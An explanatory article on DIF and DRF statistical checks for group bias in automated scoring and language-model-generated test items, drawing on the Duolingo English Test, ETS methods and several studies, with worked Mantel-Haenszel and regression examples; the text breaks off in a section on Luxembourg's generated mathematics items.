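# Differential Rater Functioning and Differential Item Functioning as Bias Checks for Automated Scoring and Generated Test Items

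## What the two checks are for

Differential item functioning (DIF) and differential rater functioning (DRF) are two forms of group bias in testing, and the statistical checks for them have the same names. DIF occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of success on the same item (a single question or task). DRF occurs when a rater scores responses of equal quality differently depending on the writer's or speaker's group. The rater can be a person or a scoring engine (software that scores written or spoken responses). In both checks, the analyst controls for ability or response quality and looks for any remaining difference between groups.

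Psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, developed both checks for tests that people wrote and scored. Test makers now also use language models to draft questions and software to score essays and speech. In *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, a guide for US state education agencies, Lorié and Dadey (2026) list bias among the problems of generated content and say that every scoring system should be validated against human ratings. They also reviewed research that uses AI to predict an item's difficulty or potential for bias before any student has answered it. They conclude that such predictions can add to data from students but cannot yet replace them.

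The Duolingo English Test is the running example here because its maker uses AI for both scoring and item generation and has published a good deal about how. The online test takes about an hour and is scored from 10 to 160. People take it mostly to apply to universities.

### How a generated item reaches the test

A generated item is a test question written by a template program or a language model. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) describes how such items are produced for a task called Interactive Reading, in which the test taker reads a passage, fills in missing words, picks out the main idea and chooses a title. Assessment specialists first define the kind of reading the task should measure. They and machine learning staff then write prompts for a language model (GPT-4 in the 2024 account), sometimes with sample passages to imitate.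 The model produces the passage, the questions, and both the right and wrong answers. For a main-idea question, the wrong answers are the main ideas of alternative texts that the developers have the model write.

Much of this output is unusable, so filtering and review follow. According to the test's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), automatic filters first remove items with discriminatory language or unacceptable words. Subject specialists then check the English and the facts, editing where necessary. Next, two or three reviewers judge each item for fairness, looking for specialist or culture-specific knowledge, stereotypes and upsetting content. According to slides from Duolingo (2024), the item then goes through trials with test takers before it goes live. It then joins the item bank, the stock of calibrated items (those with estimated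 statistical properties such as difficulty) from which the test draws.

Generated tests can have many more items than tests written by hand. A working prompt can produce hundreds or thousands of items in a short period, and Duolingo said in May 2026 that its pool had tens of thousands. The software chooses each test taker's next item based on their previous answers, so two sessions rarely share even one item.

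ETS, which makes the rival TOEFL iBT, follows a similar order for some task types. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025) reports that staff generate content for these tasks with in-house technology, then send it through the same multistage review as content that staff wrote. An ETS brochure, *Using AI to Craft Even Better Assessments*, also describes a separate review of the finished tasks for fairness, bias and disparities.

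Group bias can enter this process through the subject matter. Duolingo gives the example of cricket in an undated post on its test blog: Indian test takers are on average more familiar with the game than test takers from a number of European countries, and may say more about a picture of a match even when their English is no better. A prompt that favors a certain kind of topic can affect every item generated from it, whereas a person who writes one cricket item has made only one questionable item.

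Human review catches some of this, but reviewers can only act on what they notice, and the same post says that experts have biases of their own. Some causes also can't be found by reading the item. For example, Duolingo's analysts check whether results on picture-based items vary with the size of the test taker's screen. DIF analysis therefore comes after the reviews and uses test takers' actual answers.

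### How an engine comes to score an essay

Most reading and listening questions have a fixed answer, so simple rules can mark them. Essays and spoken answers need judgement, which the engine learns from people. For the Duolingo test's Writing Sample, a five-minute piece on a set prompt, experts wrote a rubric covering content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar. Trained raters used it to score many responses from 1 to 6, corresponding to the six levels of the Common European Framework, the usual European scale of language ability.

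The developers next turned each response into measured features. Naismith and colleagues list features such as the similarity between the response and its prompt, the proportion of advanced words, the average depth of the sentences' grammatical trees and, for speech, words per second. Another feature was the output of a language model tuned to predict how coherent a human rater would find the text. A statistical model combined the features to match the human scores as closely as possible. The developers held back some of the rated responses to measure how well the engine and raters agreed.

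The engine does well on that measure. For writing, Naismith and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between machine and human scores, and 0.87 between two human raters. For speaking, the correlations are 0.84 and 0.85. The machine-human and human-human figures are not quite comparable, because the former use human ratings averaged over a session and the latter use ratings of single responses. More importantly, a correlation over all test takers can stay high even when the engine scores one group too low. For example, if the engine took half a point off every essay by speakers of one fairly uncommon language, the correlation would hardly change.

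There are several ways for that to happen:

- The raters may mark a group down, in which case an engine built to reproduce their scores will tend to do the same.
- The rated responses may include few from some groups, so that the developers have little evidence of how the engine treats them. Burstein (2025), in *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards*, names the underrepresentation of language groups in such data as a possible source of bias.
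- A feature may pick up something other than quality. The Duolingo engine's example feature for intelligible speech is the confidence of its speech recogniser in its own transcription. If the recogniser had little exposure to an accent, its confidence could drop for speakers whom a human listener follows without trouble.

Test makers differ in how much scoring they leave to the engine afterwards. ETS says that both the AI and a human evaluate every TOEFL response, and that a second human steps in if they disagree. This guards against odd individual scores but is less effective against a bias that the human rater and the engine share, because then they agree.

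### Impact, bias and matching

The simplest way to look for unequal treatment would be to compare average scores, and on the Duolingo test some averages lie far apart. Michalowski, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test*, a report on who took the test between July 2024 and June 2025, give a mean overall score of 111.65 for women and 110.48 for men. That gap is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The differences by L1, a test taker's first language, are much larger:

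| L1 | Mean overall score |
|---|---|
| German | 132.07 |
| Spanish | 113.88 |
| Mandarin | 104.23 |
| Japanese | 90.29 |

German speakers thus score almost two standard deviations higher on average than Japanese speakers. This gap alone does not show that the test is unfair. German is closely related to English, the number of years people study English at school varies by country, and the test takers are not a representative sample of any language's speakers. Michalowski and colleagues therefore treat an observed gap as the sum of impact, which they define as the true difference between the groups, and bias, which is the rest of the gap. But in general use, and in what follows, impact means any difference in average scores between groups, which may reflect a real difference in ability.

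An invented example shows how an analyst can tell impact from bias. Two hundred people answer one item. Half belong to the reference group, which is the comparison group, and half to the focal group, for which the analyst is checking for unfair treatment. Each row contains people of about the same ability.

| Ability | Reference group: people | Reference group: correct | Focal group: people | Focal group: correct |
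|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 6 (30%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Middle | 30 | 18 (60%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| High | 50 | 45 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 69 (69%) | 100 | 51 (51%) |

This item shows impact but no DIF. The two groups do equally well in every row except the bottom one, which shows a gap of 18 percentage points. The whole gap arises because more of the focal group are in the low band, so it is not evidence that the item is biased.

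An unfair item can also produce equal averages. Suppose that on another item the reference group performs as before, while in the focal group 25 of the 50 low scorers, 24 of the 30 middle scorers and all 20 high scorers answer correctly. Each group then has 69 correct answers, but the item favours the focal group at every level of ability. An analyst who compared only averages would miss this bias and wrongly flag the earlier item, which was fair.

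Sorting people into rows of equal ability is called matching, and the measure used to sort them is the matching variable. For DIF on the Duolingo test, analysts match on the overall score, comparing people from different groups who got the same total. In practice, they usually use a regression model instead of sorting people into rows.

For DRF, the matching variable is a measure of response quality. For example, careful human raters might place 200 essays at level 4, 100 from each of two L1 groups. If the engine gives the first group an average of 4.1 and the second 3.7, the difference cannot come from quality, provided that a human score of 4 represents the same quality in both groups.

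Matching depends on how accurately the matching variable measures ability, and every test score contains some error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. Naismith and colleagues estimated it from people who took the Duolingo test twice within seven days, weighted to resemble first-time test takers in general. Reliability was 0.96 for the overall score, 0.90 for reading and 0.87 for listening, so matching on listening scores is less accurate than matching on overall scores. The standard error of the overall score is 4.38 points, which means a person whose true level is 110 would score between roughly 106 and 114 about two times in three. When groups differ a lot in average ability, as some L1 groups here do, imperfect matching can leave part of that real difference in place, and the analyst may mistake it for bias.

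### What Duolingo reports that it checks

Burstein and colleagues give the main account of the test's DRF and DIF checks. Four of the five authors worked for Duolingo, the test's maker. The chapter later appeared in the *Handbook for Assessment in the Service of Learning, Volume I*, edited by Tucker, Armour-Thomas and Gordon (2025), with the passage on the two checks essentially unchanged. The test's published standards for AI commit the company to evaluating bias in generated items, human ratings and scoring, but they carry a legal disclaimer that actual practice may at times differ from them.

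Burstein and colleagues report that Duolingo runs DRF analysis on all scorers of open-ended writing and speaking tasks. The analysts measure bias by characteristics such as gender and L1 after controlling for response quality. They check both the final score and the separate features used to compute it, since a feature can be too high for one group and too low for another without much effect on the total. Burstein and colleagues do not name the measure of response quality in describing the check, though human ratings are the obvious candidate, and they do not report how large the differences were.

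The responses for this analysis come from the same rated collection that the developers use to build and evaluate the writing engine. The analysis includes roughly equal numbers of men and women from seven L1 backgrounds: Arabic, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu, English, Spanish, Gujarati and Bengali. These languages were chosen because they are the most common among test takers and represent a broad range of language families. The gender balance keeps differences between men and women from being mistaken for differences between L1 groups.

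However, the list may be out of date, or the languages may have been counted differently. Only four of the seven (Mandarin, Spanish, English and Arabic) are among the ten most frequent L1s in Michalowski and colleagues' figures for 2024–25, and they account for about 38% of test sessions. Telugu, Gujarati and Bengali can add at most 2.7% each, so people whose L1 is not in the sample account for more than half of all sessions. French, Portuguese and Korean speakers make up 13% of all sessions. Finding no DRF across the seven languages is no evidence about speakers of other languages. Burstein and colleagues note that a change in the test-taker population may increase DIF or DRF, and Duolingo tracks the make-up of that population with weekly reports.

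The English group also needs caution because test takers report their own L1. Those who reported English averaged 119.15, well below the German speakers. Michalowski and colleagues suspect that some people misread the question and entered their first additional language. If the English group contains many speakers of other languages, differences between English and other L1s will tend to look smaller than they are.

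Duolingo conducts DIF analysis on its item bank, once a year according to its 2024 slides. Analysts examine background variables such as gender, age and nationality, both singly and in combination. For instance, they compare age groups among test takers of the same gender. Otherwise, an item might be flagged as biased against older people only because more of them are men.

Duolingo's publications differ somewhat on what happens to a flagged item. In the blog post on cricket, the company retires it from the bank so that a panel of content experts can examine it. In the chapter, it goes back for another fairness review. The 2025 manual gives the most detailed and most lenient rule. Staff keep an item with statistically significant DIF if they judge it fair and relevant to the ability the test measures, and they keep one with minor DIF if it does not unduly affect reported scores. They revise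 or retire an item only when the effect is large and they can find no defensible reason for it.

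## How differential item functioning is defined and tested

An item has DIF if the following holds at some level of ability (θ stands for ability, and the vertical bar means "given"):

P(correct | θ, reference group) ≠ P(correct | θ, focal group)

Impact, by contrast, means that the distribution of θ differs between groups. Belzak's *The regDIF R Package* (2023) defines both DIF and impact for any background variable, including continuous ones such as age.

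The definition of DIF doesn't specify a cause. One common explanation is that the item also depends on a second trait, and *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2025) sets this out formally. For example, suppose that at a certain level of English, 70% of people who know cricket answer a reading question about it correctly, as do 50% of people who don't. If half the reference group at that level knows cricket but only a tenth of the focal group does, the success rates are 60% and 52%. The question has DIF even though people with the same level of English and the same knowledge of cricket are equally likely to answer correctly in either group. This kind of DIF occurs only if the second trait affects the answer and people of equal ability in the two groups differ in that trait.

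Whether an item that shows DIF is unfair depends on what the test is for. In *A DIF Primer*, a guide to practice at ETS, Zieky (2003) gives the example of a question about breast cancer on a licensing test for nurses. Women may find it easier than men with the same total score do. If all nurses ought to know the answer, the question is fair, though it might be unfair on a test of general knowledge. Zieky therefore treats DIF as a reason to review a question, not as proof of bias.

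DIF is uniform when the same group has the advantage at every level of ability. It is non-uniform when the advantage changes with ability, and it may even pass from one group to the other. For example, an item may favor the focal group among weaker test takers and the reference group among stronger ones. A method that averages over ability levels can miss this kind of DIF because the opposite differences cancel.

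### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The oldest of the methods still in wide use came from biostatistics. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, showed how to use it on test items. The analyst sorts test takers into strata by the matching variable, usually the total score, and counts right and wrong answers in each stratum. Real analyses often use one stratum per score point. Two are enough to show the arithmetic:

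| Stratum | Reference: right | Reference: wrong | Focal: right | Focal: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| High scores | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

The method compares the two groups' odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. In the low stratum the reference group's odds are 1.5 and the focal group's are 1, a ratio of 1.5. In the high stratum the odds are 4 and 2.33, a ratio of 1.71.

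To pool the strata, the analyst multiplies the reference group's right answers by the focal group's wrong answers in each stratum, divides by the number of people in the stratum, and adds up the results. The analyst then does the same with the reference group's wrong answers and the focal group's right ones, and divides the first sum by the second. Both strata here have 200 people, so that number cancels:

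(60 × 50 + 80 × 30) / (40 × 50 + 20 × 70) = 5400 / 3400 = 1.59

Among people with similar scores, then, the reference group's odds of answering correctly are about 1.59 times the focal group's.

That could still be due to chance. Without DIF, the groups would share the right answers in each stratum in proportion to their size. The reference group should therefore have about 55 of the 110 right answers in the low stratum, and it has 60. In the high stratum it should have 75 and has 80. The total excess is 10 answers. Chance alone would make this total vary with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so the excess is 2.1 standard deviations from zero (z = 2.1), above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. The standard test also subtracts half an answer from the excess because counts are whole numbers. This lowers z to 2.03, still just above the threshold.

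### The A/B/C scale

ETS converts the pooled odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty, and calls the result MH D-DIF:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(1.59) = −1.09

A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical around zero, so odds ratios of 2 and ½ become −1.63 and +1.63.

ETS then puts each item in one of three categories, for which Zieky gives these rules:

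- **A:** the value is below 1 in size, or not significantly different from zero.
- **B:** everything that is neither A nor C.
- **C:** the value is at least 1.5 in size and also significantly greater than 1 in size.

The example item is in category B. Some software adds a sign to the letter. In the notation of Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, the item would be B−, because the DIF is against the focal group.

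Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, translate the boundaries into chances of a correct answer. If half the reference group answers an item correctly, a value of −1 means that just under 40% of the focal group does, and a value of −1.5 means that about 35% does.

The rules use size as well as significance because almost any difference is significant in a large sample. Cichrová and colleagues showed this with simulated tests. In one set of conditions, with a sample size of 10,000 and sizeable DIF in a few items, 36% of the items without DIF still tested as statistically significant. All of these false positives were negligible in size, so an analyst who used the categories would have disregarded them.

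Small samples create the opposite problem. If every count in the example were halved, MH D-DIF would still be −1.09, but z would drop to about 1.5 and the item would move to category A. Even with all 400 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.1 to −0.1, which covers differences from trivial to very large. The letter category is used to decide what to do with an item and is a rough guide to how much DIF it has.

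According to Zieky's 2003 description, ETS staff assembling a test chose A items first and used B items when they ran short of A items. They could use a C item only if the test plan required it, and they had to document the reason and get a second reviewer to agree. If the statistics became available only after people had taken the test, reviewers who had not worked on the test examined each C item before ETS reported scores, and ETS dropped any they judged possibly unfair.

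### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel test is designed for uniform DIF and can miss nonuniform DIF entirely. Suppose the groups in the example swap results in the high stratum, so that the reference group has 70 right and 30 wrong, and the focal group has 80 right and 20 wrong. Each group now has a ten-point advantage in one stratum. The pooled odds ratio is (60 × 50 + 70 × 20) / (40 × 50 + 30 × 80) = 4400 / 4400 = 1.

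Logistic regression can detect such a crossing. In the version that Swaminathan and Rogers proposed in 1990, the analyst models the logarithm of each person's odds of a correct answer:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, and θ is the matching variable, for example a standardized total score. The coefficient β₂ shifts the focal group's log-odds by the same amount at every ability level, which is uniform DIF. The coefficient β₃ makes the gap between the groups grow or shrink with ability, which is non-uniform DIF. The analyst fits the model with ability alone, adds the group term, then adds the product of group and ability, and tests after each addition whether the fit improves more than chance would explain.

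With the original data and the two strata coded 0 and 1, the group coefficient is −0.46. Multiplying it by 2.35 gives −1.09, which matches the Mantel-Haenszel result. Adding the product term makes almost no difference. With the swapped stratum, β₃ is 0.94, or 2.2 standard errors from zero, so the regression detects the DIF that the pooled odds ratio missed.

Analysts often measure the size of the effect by the change in R², usually Nagelkerke's version. Here R² ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model predicts the answers than the overall success rate does. In the original example, R² is 0.060 with ability alone and 0.075 with the group added, a change of 0.015. Testing researchers have disagreed widely about whether a change of this size is large.

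### Comparing item response curves

A further approach starts from item response theory, a family of models that estimate people's abilities and the properties of items together. In a common version, the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of answering an item correctly follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. The difficulty b is the ability at which this chance is 50%, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises. The analyst tests for DIF by estimating a curve for each group and comparing them. If only b differs, one curve is shifted sideways from the other, which is called uniform DIF. If a differs, the curves cross.

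The area between the curves measures the size of the DIF. For a pure sideways shift, it equals the difference in b. When the curves cross, the analyst has to count all of the area as positive, or the parts on either side of the crossing cancel. A given shift matters more on a steep item, so Cichrová and colleagues multiply the area by the item's discrimination, which makes it comparable with the log-odds measures. A plain area also gives equal weight to every ability level, including levels with very few test takers. The analyst can weight it by the number of people at each level, but the result then depends on who took the test.

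Before comparing the curves, the analyst has to put both groups on the same ability scale, but the answers alone don't determine how to do this. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025) illustrate the problem in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* with two accounts of the same data. In one, Group A has lower average ability than Group B and 40% of the items favor Group A. In the other, the groups are equally able and the remaining 60% of the items favor Group B. No statistical test can distinguish the two accounts. Analysts therefore either treat some items as free of DIF and use them as anchors, or assume that most items are free of DIF. Under the second assumption, a bias shared by most of an item bank will look like impact, a real difference in ability between the groups.

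### One item, three verdicts

Each of these methods has its own measure of DIF size, with its own cut-offs. For the change in R², Zumbo and Thomas suggested 0.13 and 0.26 in 1997 as the lower limits for moderate and large DIF. Jodoin and Gierl lowered these to 0.035 and 0.07 in 2001. Cichrová and colleagues have since proposed cut-offs that align the measures with the Mantel-Haenszel scale, keeping its boundaries of 1 and 1.5.

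The table adds a third measure, the difference between the groups' proportions of correct answers, averaged over the strata. In the worked example, it is 10 percentage points in both.

| Measure | Value (size) | Older cut-offs | Older class | 2026 cut-offs | 2026 class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MH D-DIF | 1.09 | 1 and 1.5 | Moderate | 1 and 1.5 | Moderate |
| Change in R² | 0.015 | 0.035 and 0.07 | Negligible | 0.010 and 0.021 | Moderate |
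| Difference in proportions | 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.10 | Large | 0.084 and 0.116 | Moderate |

With the older cut-offs, an analyst could report the same 400 answers as negligible, moderate or large DIF by choosing the measure.

To set and test the new cut-offs, Cichrová and colleagues simulated 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length, ability difference and amount of DIF, running each 1,000 times. For uniform DIF, the change in R² classified 27% of the DIF items correctly with the 2001 cut-offs and 63% with the new ones, compared with 59% for the Mantel-Haenszel measure. Non-uniform DIF is harder to classify. Its new cut-offs for the change in R² are much lower, at 0.002 and 0.008, and accuracy rose from 9% to 42%.

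These percentages partly reflect how the simulation defined a correct classification. Cichrová and colleagues set the true class of each item by the area between its curves, with boundaries at 0.426 and 0.638, which are the Mantel-Haenszel boundaries of 1 and 1.5 divided by 2.35. The simulation is good evidence that the measures now agree better with the ETS scale, but not that 1 and 1.5 were the right boundaries. Half of the simulated DIF items had large DIF, probably a far higher share than in a test that has been through review. Among items with negligible DIF, the share that the change in R² classified correctly fell from 51% to 38%.

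Under the new cut-offs, the measures don't always agree on real data either. Cichrová and colleagues tried the cut-offs on a survey in which 180,553 adolescents aged 11 or 15 reported their health complaints. At the same overall level of complaints, the 15-year-olds were more likely to report trouble sleeping. Under the older cut-offs, the difference on this item was negligible, moderate or large depending on the measure. Under the new ones, it was still large by the odds-ratio measures, but it rose to moderate by the change in R² and fell to negligible by one version of the difference in proportions. Several of the values lay close to a boundary, where any set of categories will put similar results in different classes. Reporting the value along with the class partly avoids this problem.

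The new cut-offs are meant for comparing two groups on items marked right or wrong. Analysts using other designs still need cut-offs from other sources.

### What to match on

All of these methods depend on the matching variable, and the total score has a weakness in that role because it includes the items being tested. According to Zieky, ETS deals with this by first running a preliminary DIF analysis and removing any items with high DIF values from the matching score. Analysts then match people on the revised score and calculate the final DIF statistics.

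Cleaning the total does not help if it measures the wrong mix of skills. Zieky's example is a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. People with equal totals are roughly equal in algebra but may differ in geometry, so the geometry questions can show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them. A language test that adds up reading, listening, writing and speaking can have the same problem. If people with equal overall scores differ in listening skill depending on their L1, a good listening item may show DIF between L1 groups.

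In an adaptive test, the number of correct answers cannot serve as the matching variable, because the software gives harder questions to people who are doing well. In the two-parameter model, a person with an ability of 1 who answers questions of difficulty 1 will get about half of them right, and so will a person with an ability of −1 who answers questions of difficulty −1. Matching on the number of correct answers would treat them as equals, though the first person is far more able.

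Analysts match test takers on an estimate of ability that accounts for the questions each person received. Roughly, the estimate is the value of θ that makes the person's right and wrong answers most likely, given the difficulty and discrimination of those questions. Because the whole item bank is calibrated on one scale, two people can be matched even if they had no question in common. For the Duolingo test, analysts match on the overall score. Errors in the calibration make the estimate less accurate, however, and if many of a person's questions have DIF, the estimate will be somewhat biased too.

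### Several background variables at once

The methods so far compare two groups at a time. Belzak (2023), in *The Multidimensionality of Measurement Bias in High‐Stakes Testing*, argues that testing each variable separately can miss more complicated forms of bias. An item might disadvantage older women without disadvantaging older people or women in general. But testing every variable and combination separately would mean thousands of tests on a large bank, and at the 5% level, about one in twenty tests of items with no DIF would still flag the item.

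Belzak, who works at Duolingo, uses a technique called regularization. In the version that *The regDIF R Package* describes, the model allows every background variable to change both the difficulty and the discrimination of every item. It also allows average ability, and the spread of ability, to vary with the same variables, so that impact has somewhere to go. The fitting procedure then charges a price for DIF. It maximizes:

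fit to the data − τ × (sum of the absolute sizes of all DIF effects)

This type of penalty is known as the lasso. When τ is large, the penalty keeps every DIF effect at exactly zero. The software lowers τ in steps, typically 100 of them, and an effect enters the model once it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The software then picks the step with the best value of the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes each additional effect. The analyst does not have to choose anchor items beforehand.

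Belzak demonstrates the method on simulated answers to six items with three background variables: age, gender and which of several studies a person took part in. Of the 36 possible DIF effects, six were real. The method found four of these and reported two false ones. The two it missed were both differences in discrimination, or non-uniform DIF. This is a single small illustration. In the larger simulations that Belzak summarizes, the lasso produced fewer false positives than the classical tests in large samples and on scales with a lot of DIF, and was about as good at finding real effects.

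Duolingo's test blog describes the benefit a little differently, quoting Belzak as saying that the method is much more sensitive than earlier ones to small effects of bias. The method can find combined effects that nobody would have tested for, but for a single small effect, its main advantage in simulations is that it raises fewer false alarms. Its penalty shrinks every effect toward zero, which makes small effects harder to detect.

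For a long time, software was too slow to handle many items, variables and people together. Belzak and Bauer (2024) developed a faster estimation procedure. Lyu and colleagues raise two other objections. First, Belzak's study of high-stakes testing matched people on total scores, which DIF can contaminate. Second, the usual lasso needs a reference group. With several L1 groups, it pulls each focal group toward the reference group and ignores how the focal groups differ from one another, so the items it flags can depend on which group the analyst chose as the reference.

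Their alternative penalizes the differences between all pairs of groups. In their example, an item without DIF has estimated difficulties of 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0 in four groups. The differences add up to 0.2 when measured against the first group, but to 0.6 across all six pairs, so the penalty for treating the item as unequally difficult is three times as large. They also cap the penalty so that it doesn't keep shrinking differences that are clearly real. A method without a reference group is appealing for a test whose users speak dozens of first languages.

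### When ability itself defines the groups

Any of these methods will produce numbers for any two groups, even groups for which testing for differential item functioning makes no sense. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a 22-question multiple-choice exam for a university course on natural language processing, which 45 students took. The analysis covered 17 questions, because on the other five the students were either all right or all wrong. To check whether the questions worked differently for stronger and weaker students, Wróblewska and colleagues estimated each student's ability, split the class at the median into high and low groups, and ran a logistic regression of each answer on ability and group.

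Two questions stood out. At the same estimated ability, the high group's log-odds were 3.45 higher on one (p = 0.0029) and 76.61 higher on the other (p = 0.0041). Wróblewska and colleagues concluded that both questions might be biased by some unmeasured difference between students, such as familiarity with the wording, and should be reviewed.

The review may be worthwhile, but the result is not evidence of group bias. DIF compares people of equal ability from different groups. Here the groups were formed by splitting students at the median ability estimate, so apart from ties at the median, no student in one group has the same estimate as a student in the other. A Mantel-Haenszel analysis with narrow strata would have revealed the problem, because each stratum would contain only one group, both sums would be zero, and the odds ratio would be undefined.

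Logistic regression still produces an estimate because it assumes a shape for the relationship between ability and success. If the real relationship bends or jumps near the median, the group term reflects the difference between the real and assumed curves. A significant coefficient then means that the assumed curve fits the question badly, which can be useful to know but has nothing to do with who the students are.

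The larger coefficient is suspiciously large, since a shift of 76.61 in log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2 × 10³³. Coefficients of this size usually appear when some combination of the predictors perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The fit then keeps improving as the coefficients grow, and the software stops at an arbitrary point. Perfect separation can easily happen with only 45 students. The published parameters for this question imply that a student of average ability had about a 97% chance of getting it right, so perhaps only one or two of the 45 got it wrong.

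It is also somewhat unclear what the ability estimate measured. Wróblewska and colleagues describe a model with a single underlying trait, fitted to both the students' exam answers and their star ratings of the questions. Ten of the 17 questions, including the two flagged ones, have negative discrimination, which means students with higher estimates did worse on them. The "high" group may partly consist of students who liked the questions.

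Wróblewska and colleagues mention that questions written by a language model might favor students who are used to the way chatbots phrase things. To test this with a DIF analysis, they could ask students how often they use chatbots, group them by their answers, and match the groups on ability as measured by the exam alone. This would take many more than 45 students, but the comparison would be possible because students of equal ability can differ in how much they use chatbots.

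## What DIF studies of generated items have found

In an early comparison from 2023, Duolingo researchers looked for DIF in human-written and AI-generated items from the company's English test. Human reviewers had already checked both sets for fairness and bias. The two sets showed similar amounts of DIF overall, but the amounts differed for certain groups of test takers.

The differences between groups matter because generated and human-written items can have the same overall rate of DIF even when the generated items are worse for one group. For example, 5% of the items in each set might have DIF. If the human-written items with DIF disadvantage many different groups, while the generated items with DIF all disadvantage speakers of the same first language, those speakers are worse off with the generated set.

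The researchers concluded that people cannot spot every bias in advance, however the items are produced. They recommended that test makers choose reviewers who are as diverse as the test takers. This is a sensible precaution, but the comparison did not test it, which would require having different panels review the same items. The analysis also covered only uniform DIF, and it used test takers' operating systems as a rough proxy for socioeconomic status, since Mac users tend to be better off.

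Since every item had passed a fairness review, the result says little about what a language model produces with less human help.

### Generated questions in Polish schools

In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues tested items much closer to a model's raw output. They had GPT-4o write new fourth-grade questions in Polish and mixed 96 of these with 96 real questions from TIMSS, an international assessment of mathematics and science.

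A third of the generated questions came from a simple prompt and a third from a longer one that asked for more challenging questions. The researchers picked the rest from an earlier batch, mainly because experts had rated them highly. They threw out duplicates and questions without a correct answer, and edited the others only to fix obvious errors such as misspellings.

Pupils from 36 schools in southern Poland took the test in the fall of 2024, and the researchers kept the answers of 604 boys and 597 girls. Each pupil saw a quarter of the questions, so about 300 pupils answered each one.

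Muszyński and colleagues tested for gender DIF with logistic regression, checking for uniform and non-uniform DIF together. They matched boys and girls on ability in the subject, estimated from the TIMSS and generated questions combined. With 95 usable questions in each subject, some would appear to have DIF by chance, so they applied Holm's correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/95, the next smallest with 0.05/94, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

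Four of the 190 questions had statistically significant DIF. All four were science questions, two from TIMSS and two from GPT-4o. Three were about electrical conductivity and favored boys. The fourth, a generated question about staying healthy, favored girls. The changes in R² ranged from 0.049 to 0.058, which is moderate by the 2001 cut-offs the researchers used but large by the 2026 cut-offs of Cichrová and colleagues.

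The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study could detect only very large differences. By a rough calculation, a question of medium difficulty needed DIF of about 2 on the ETS scale to have a 50% chance of being flagged, and ETS treats 1.5 as large. Without the correction, 33 questions (20 from TIMSS and 13 generated) have p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce nine or ten. So there was probably more gender DIF than the four flags suggest. There is no sign that the generated questions had more of it than the TIMSS ones, and the difference between 20 and 13 could easily be due to chance.

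On most other measures, the generated questions did worse, although fewer of them had a wrong answer that almost nobody chose:

| Problem | TIMSS questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender DIF | 2 | 2 |
| Negative discrimination | 0 | 4 |
| Low discrimination | 6 | 11 |
| Too easy | 4 | 14 |
| Too difficult | 1 | 18 |
| Poor fit to the statistical model | 5 | 11 |
| A wrong answer that almost nobody chose | 23 | 16 |
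| At least one of these problems | 37 | 55 |

Negative discrimination is the most serious of these faults, but a question with it can still pass a DIF check if it misleads strong male and female students equally.

The poor match in difficulty also makes the DIF results harder to interpret, because there are few wrong answers to compare on a very easy question and few right answers on a very hard one. The three largest changes in R² in the study (0.107, 0.105 and 0.084) were all on generated questions, but none was significant after correction. R² can exaggerate differences on very easy or very hard questions because there is so little variation to explain. The question at 0.107 had an uncorrected p-value of 0.49, so there is no real evidence of DIF. The other two had uncorrected p-values of 0.002 and 0.007, and a larger sample might well have confirmed DIF in both.

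Generated questions can discriminate at least as well as established ones. In the field study *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), 36% of the generated questions had high or very high discrimination, compared with 21% of questions from standardized tests. The estimated probability that the generated questions were better on average was about 85%, which is only moderate evidence. The Polish results came from one model, two school subjects and a language with less training material than English, so the quality gap may not carry over to other tests.

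The DIF results are also limited because gender was the only background variable in the analysis and schools left out pupils who were not native speakers of Polish. The study therefore provides no evidence about DIF by first language, where a language model's choice of words and settings might matter more than it does for gender.

### Testing the design instead of the item

Both of these comparisons tested finished items one by one. When many items come from the same design, an analyst can instead test which part of the design functions differently across groups. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) did this for Luxembourg's national school assessment, using mathematics questions generated by a template program rather than a language model. The questions relied on pictures and used little text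 because many pupils in Luxembourg do not speak the language of instruction at home.

Specialists wrote 48 templates, called item models, for grades 1, 3 and 5. Half covered numbers and operations, and half covered space and shape. The program produced 612 items from these templates. The main mathematics test was taken by 35,058 pupils, and about 22,400 of them, chosen at random, also received a booklet of generated items. Each booklet went to between 365 and 818 pupils.

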